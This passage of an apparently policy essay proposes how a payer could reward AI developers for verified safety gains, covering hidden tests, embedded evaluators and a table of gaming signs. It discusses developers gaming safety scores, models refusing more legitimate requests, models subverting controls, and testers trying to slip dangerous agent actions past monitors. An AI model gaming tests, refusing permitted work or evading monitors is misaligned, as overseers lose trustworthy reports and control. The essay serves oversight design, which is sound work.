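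One solution is to pay only for improvement beyond the margin of error. Heron would then get nothing, and Tarn would get about $14 million instead of $25 million. With 1,600 trials, the margin would halve and Tarn would get about $20 million. Tarn would therefore have a reason to ask for a longer test, whereas developers usually benefit from shorter ones. But this rule would underpay honest developers on average.

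A cap limits how much a developer can gain by faking, and it halves what Heron would get from the public test. But Tarn reaches the $20 million cap at a failure rate of 6%, so it would earn nothing more for reducing the rate further. The Treasury should set the cap at the point where it stops trusting the score to measure real safety.

**The usefulness requirement.** Suppose the Treasury pays in full if the new model completes at least 95% of the legitimate tasks that last year's model could do, with the payment falling steadily to zero at 90%. Tarn's model completes 97%, so Tarn keeps its $20 million. Heron's completes 92%, so it keeps two-fifths of its payment. A strict cutoff at 95% would be simpler, but a model with a true completion rate of 96% would have about a 13% chance of scoring below the cutoff on a test of 400 tasks, and its developer would then lose the whole payment.

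### How nuclear plants pay for poor ratings

The US nuclear industry has tied money to safety ratings for decades. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. A team that includes staff from other companies' plants visits each plant about every two years, watches people work, and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Company heads learn the grades at a private meeting. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that covers damage to its members' plants, considers the grades when it sets premiums.

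A separate insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, covers harm to the public and does its own inspections. Trout explains that it converts the results into an "Engineering Rating Factor", which can add a surcharge to a site's basic premium.

According to NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners buy $500 million of private liability cover for each site, and the whole insurance pool exceeds $16 billion. Most of the pool would come from charges on every reactor owner after an accident, including owners that were not involved. NEIL can also charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, though it had never done so when the credit-rating company AM Best reviewed it in 2020. A member paying $3 million a year could therefore owe $30 million because of another company's accident, so it has good reason to want strict inspections.

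It is much less clear that the premiums have made plants safer. US reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, but regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Trout reports that the Engineering Rating Factor correlates with regulators' reports and with an INPO safety index. This suggests that different inspectors worry about the same plants, but it doesn't show that surcharges led operators to fix them. INPO keeps its grades private, so outsiders can't easily calculate what a better grade is worth. Company heads may also care less about the money than about the embarrassment of a bad grade in front of their peers.

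Nuclear operators rarely compete for the same customers, so they can let one another's engineers into their control rooms. But Tarn would not want Heron's engineers reading its training code. An AI scheme therefore needs inspectors from outside the industry, and whoever runs it has to persuade developers to let them in.

### Who can check the results

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR what it calls employee-like access. They use company laptops and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks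 the redactions are justified.

Anthropic had broader rights over METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic's research pace. METR says Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that report, though METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot send its examiners away. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The first objection matters more to a payer, but a contract could address it by stopping payments to Tarn if Tarn ended the testers' access. Social ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, but a tester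 with close friends at Tarn should not score its models.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, during training, in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
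- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which a test before release would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of OpenAI's September pledge of employee-level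 access. He also quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Many of these limits concern what the public sees, and a payer could ask to see more. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under a payment scheme, the Treasury should get unredacted findings too. Tarn could then protect its trade secrets from Heron without hiding a bad score from the Treasury.

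Some protections for trade secrets would also make payments less reliable. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes a proposal to bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once. If different people test Tarn and Heron, a difference in scores may come from the testers. The Treasury would need both teams to run the same tests in the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

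All these arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first US state to do so. Ziosi describes the California law that inspired Illinois's as "trust but verify", meaning that developers design their own safety practices and public bodies check what they claim. An audit of this kind could confirm that Tarn kept its promises even if Tarn had promised very little.

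A payer can get around this by choosing the claims itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. For example, the Treasury could offer to pay if Tarn's monitors catch 90% of dangerous actions by its own agents, and have the testers try to get such actions past the monitors.

### Who should pay the tester

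Testers who depend on a developer's money have a reason to please it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. METR has other funding, including about $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

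An evaluator that refuses fees can still have a financial interest in the developer it evaluates. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have more to gain from a good relationship with the developer than from any fee.

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned some factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The new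 system made them about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories under it cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. But an AI payer could copy all the changes. If the Treasury set aside 5% of its $100 million pool, it would have $5 million a year to hire testers, buy computing time and repeat some of the tests. It should assign testers to developers at random, though there are so few qualified organizations that Tarn might still guess which one would test it.

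### Replacing the tests

The Treasury should replace the hidden cases after every round because a developer may keep copies of them. New cases may be harder or easier than the old ones, which could change a score even if the model stayed the same. To correct for this, testers should also run last year's model on the new cases.

Suppose Tarn's old model failed 10% of the old cases and fails 16% of the new ones. Its new model fails 8% of the new ones. Comparing that 8% with last year's 10% would suggest that Tarn had cut its failures by a fifth, when it had cut them in half. Multiplying the new rate by 10/16 converts it to the old scale, giving 5%. The conversion is only approximate, because the new cases may be harder for some models than for others.

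The Treasury should also replace a test early if it no longer distinguishes between developers. When every model fails less than 1% of the time, most of the differences between them in a 400-trial test are due to chance. Keeping a second set of cases ready would let the Treasury replace the test without suspending payments.

### Signs that developers are gaming the scheme

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so the response should be one that an honest developer could accept.

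| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Public scores improve much faster than hidden ones | The hidden cases got harder | Run last year's model on both tests, and pay only on the hidden one |
| Many results fall just inside a threshold | Developers stop improving once they pass | Retest the closest results, and replace the threshold with a slope |
| Near-miss reports fall while use grows | The models improved | Plant fake near misses and see how many the developer finds |
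| The model refuses more legitimate requests | A new law requires it | Add new legitimate tasks, and reduce the payment if the model fails them |
| The tested model does better than the one customers use | The developer updated it after the test | Buy access anonymously, repeat the test, and pay on the worse result |
| One tester gives a developer unusually good scores | The tester is less skilled | Have a second team repeat the test |
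| The developer asks to exclude more systems | They hold customers' private data | Inspect them without copying the data, or give them the worst score |
| Scores improve but small harms do not | Customers use the model for riskier work | Replay real conversations, and pay less per point until the two agree |

The payer can decide in advance how large a gap between public and hidden test results should count as a sign of something other than luck. In the two-developer example, each model failed at the same rate on both tests last year. If each test has 400 trials, luck will rarely produce a gap of more than about three points this year. Tarn's gap of one point is within that range, but Heron's gap of seven points is well outside it.

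A payer who watches for many signs will get false alarms. If each of the eight independently has a 5% chance of appearing by luck in a given year, an honest developer has a 34% chance of showing at least one. A sign should therefore lead to another test, not straight to a fine. The Treasury can also base Heron's payment on the hidden test without proving that Heron cheated, as long as it wrote that rule into the contract before anyone saw the scores.

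Retesting takes time, so the Treasury should hold back part of each payment until the retesting is finished. If it kept half of Tarn's $20 million for a year, the delay would cost Tarn about $500,000 at 5% interest, but the Treasury could correct an overpayment of up to $10 million without suing Tarn.
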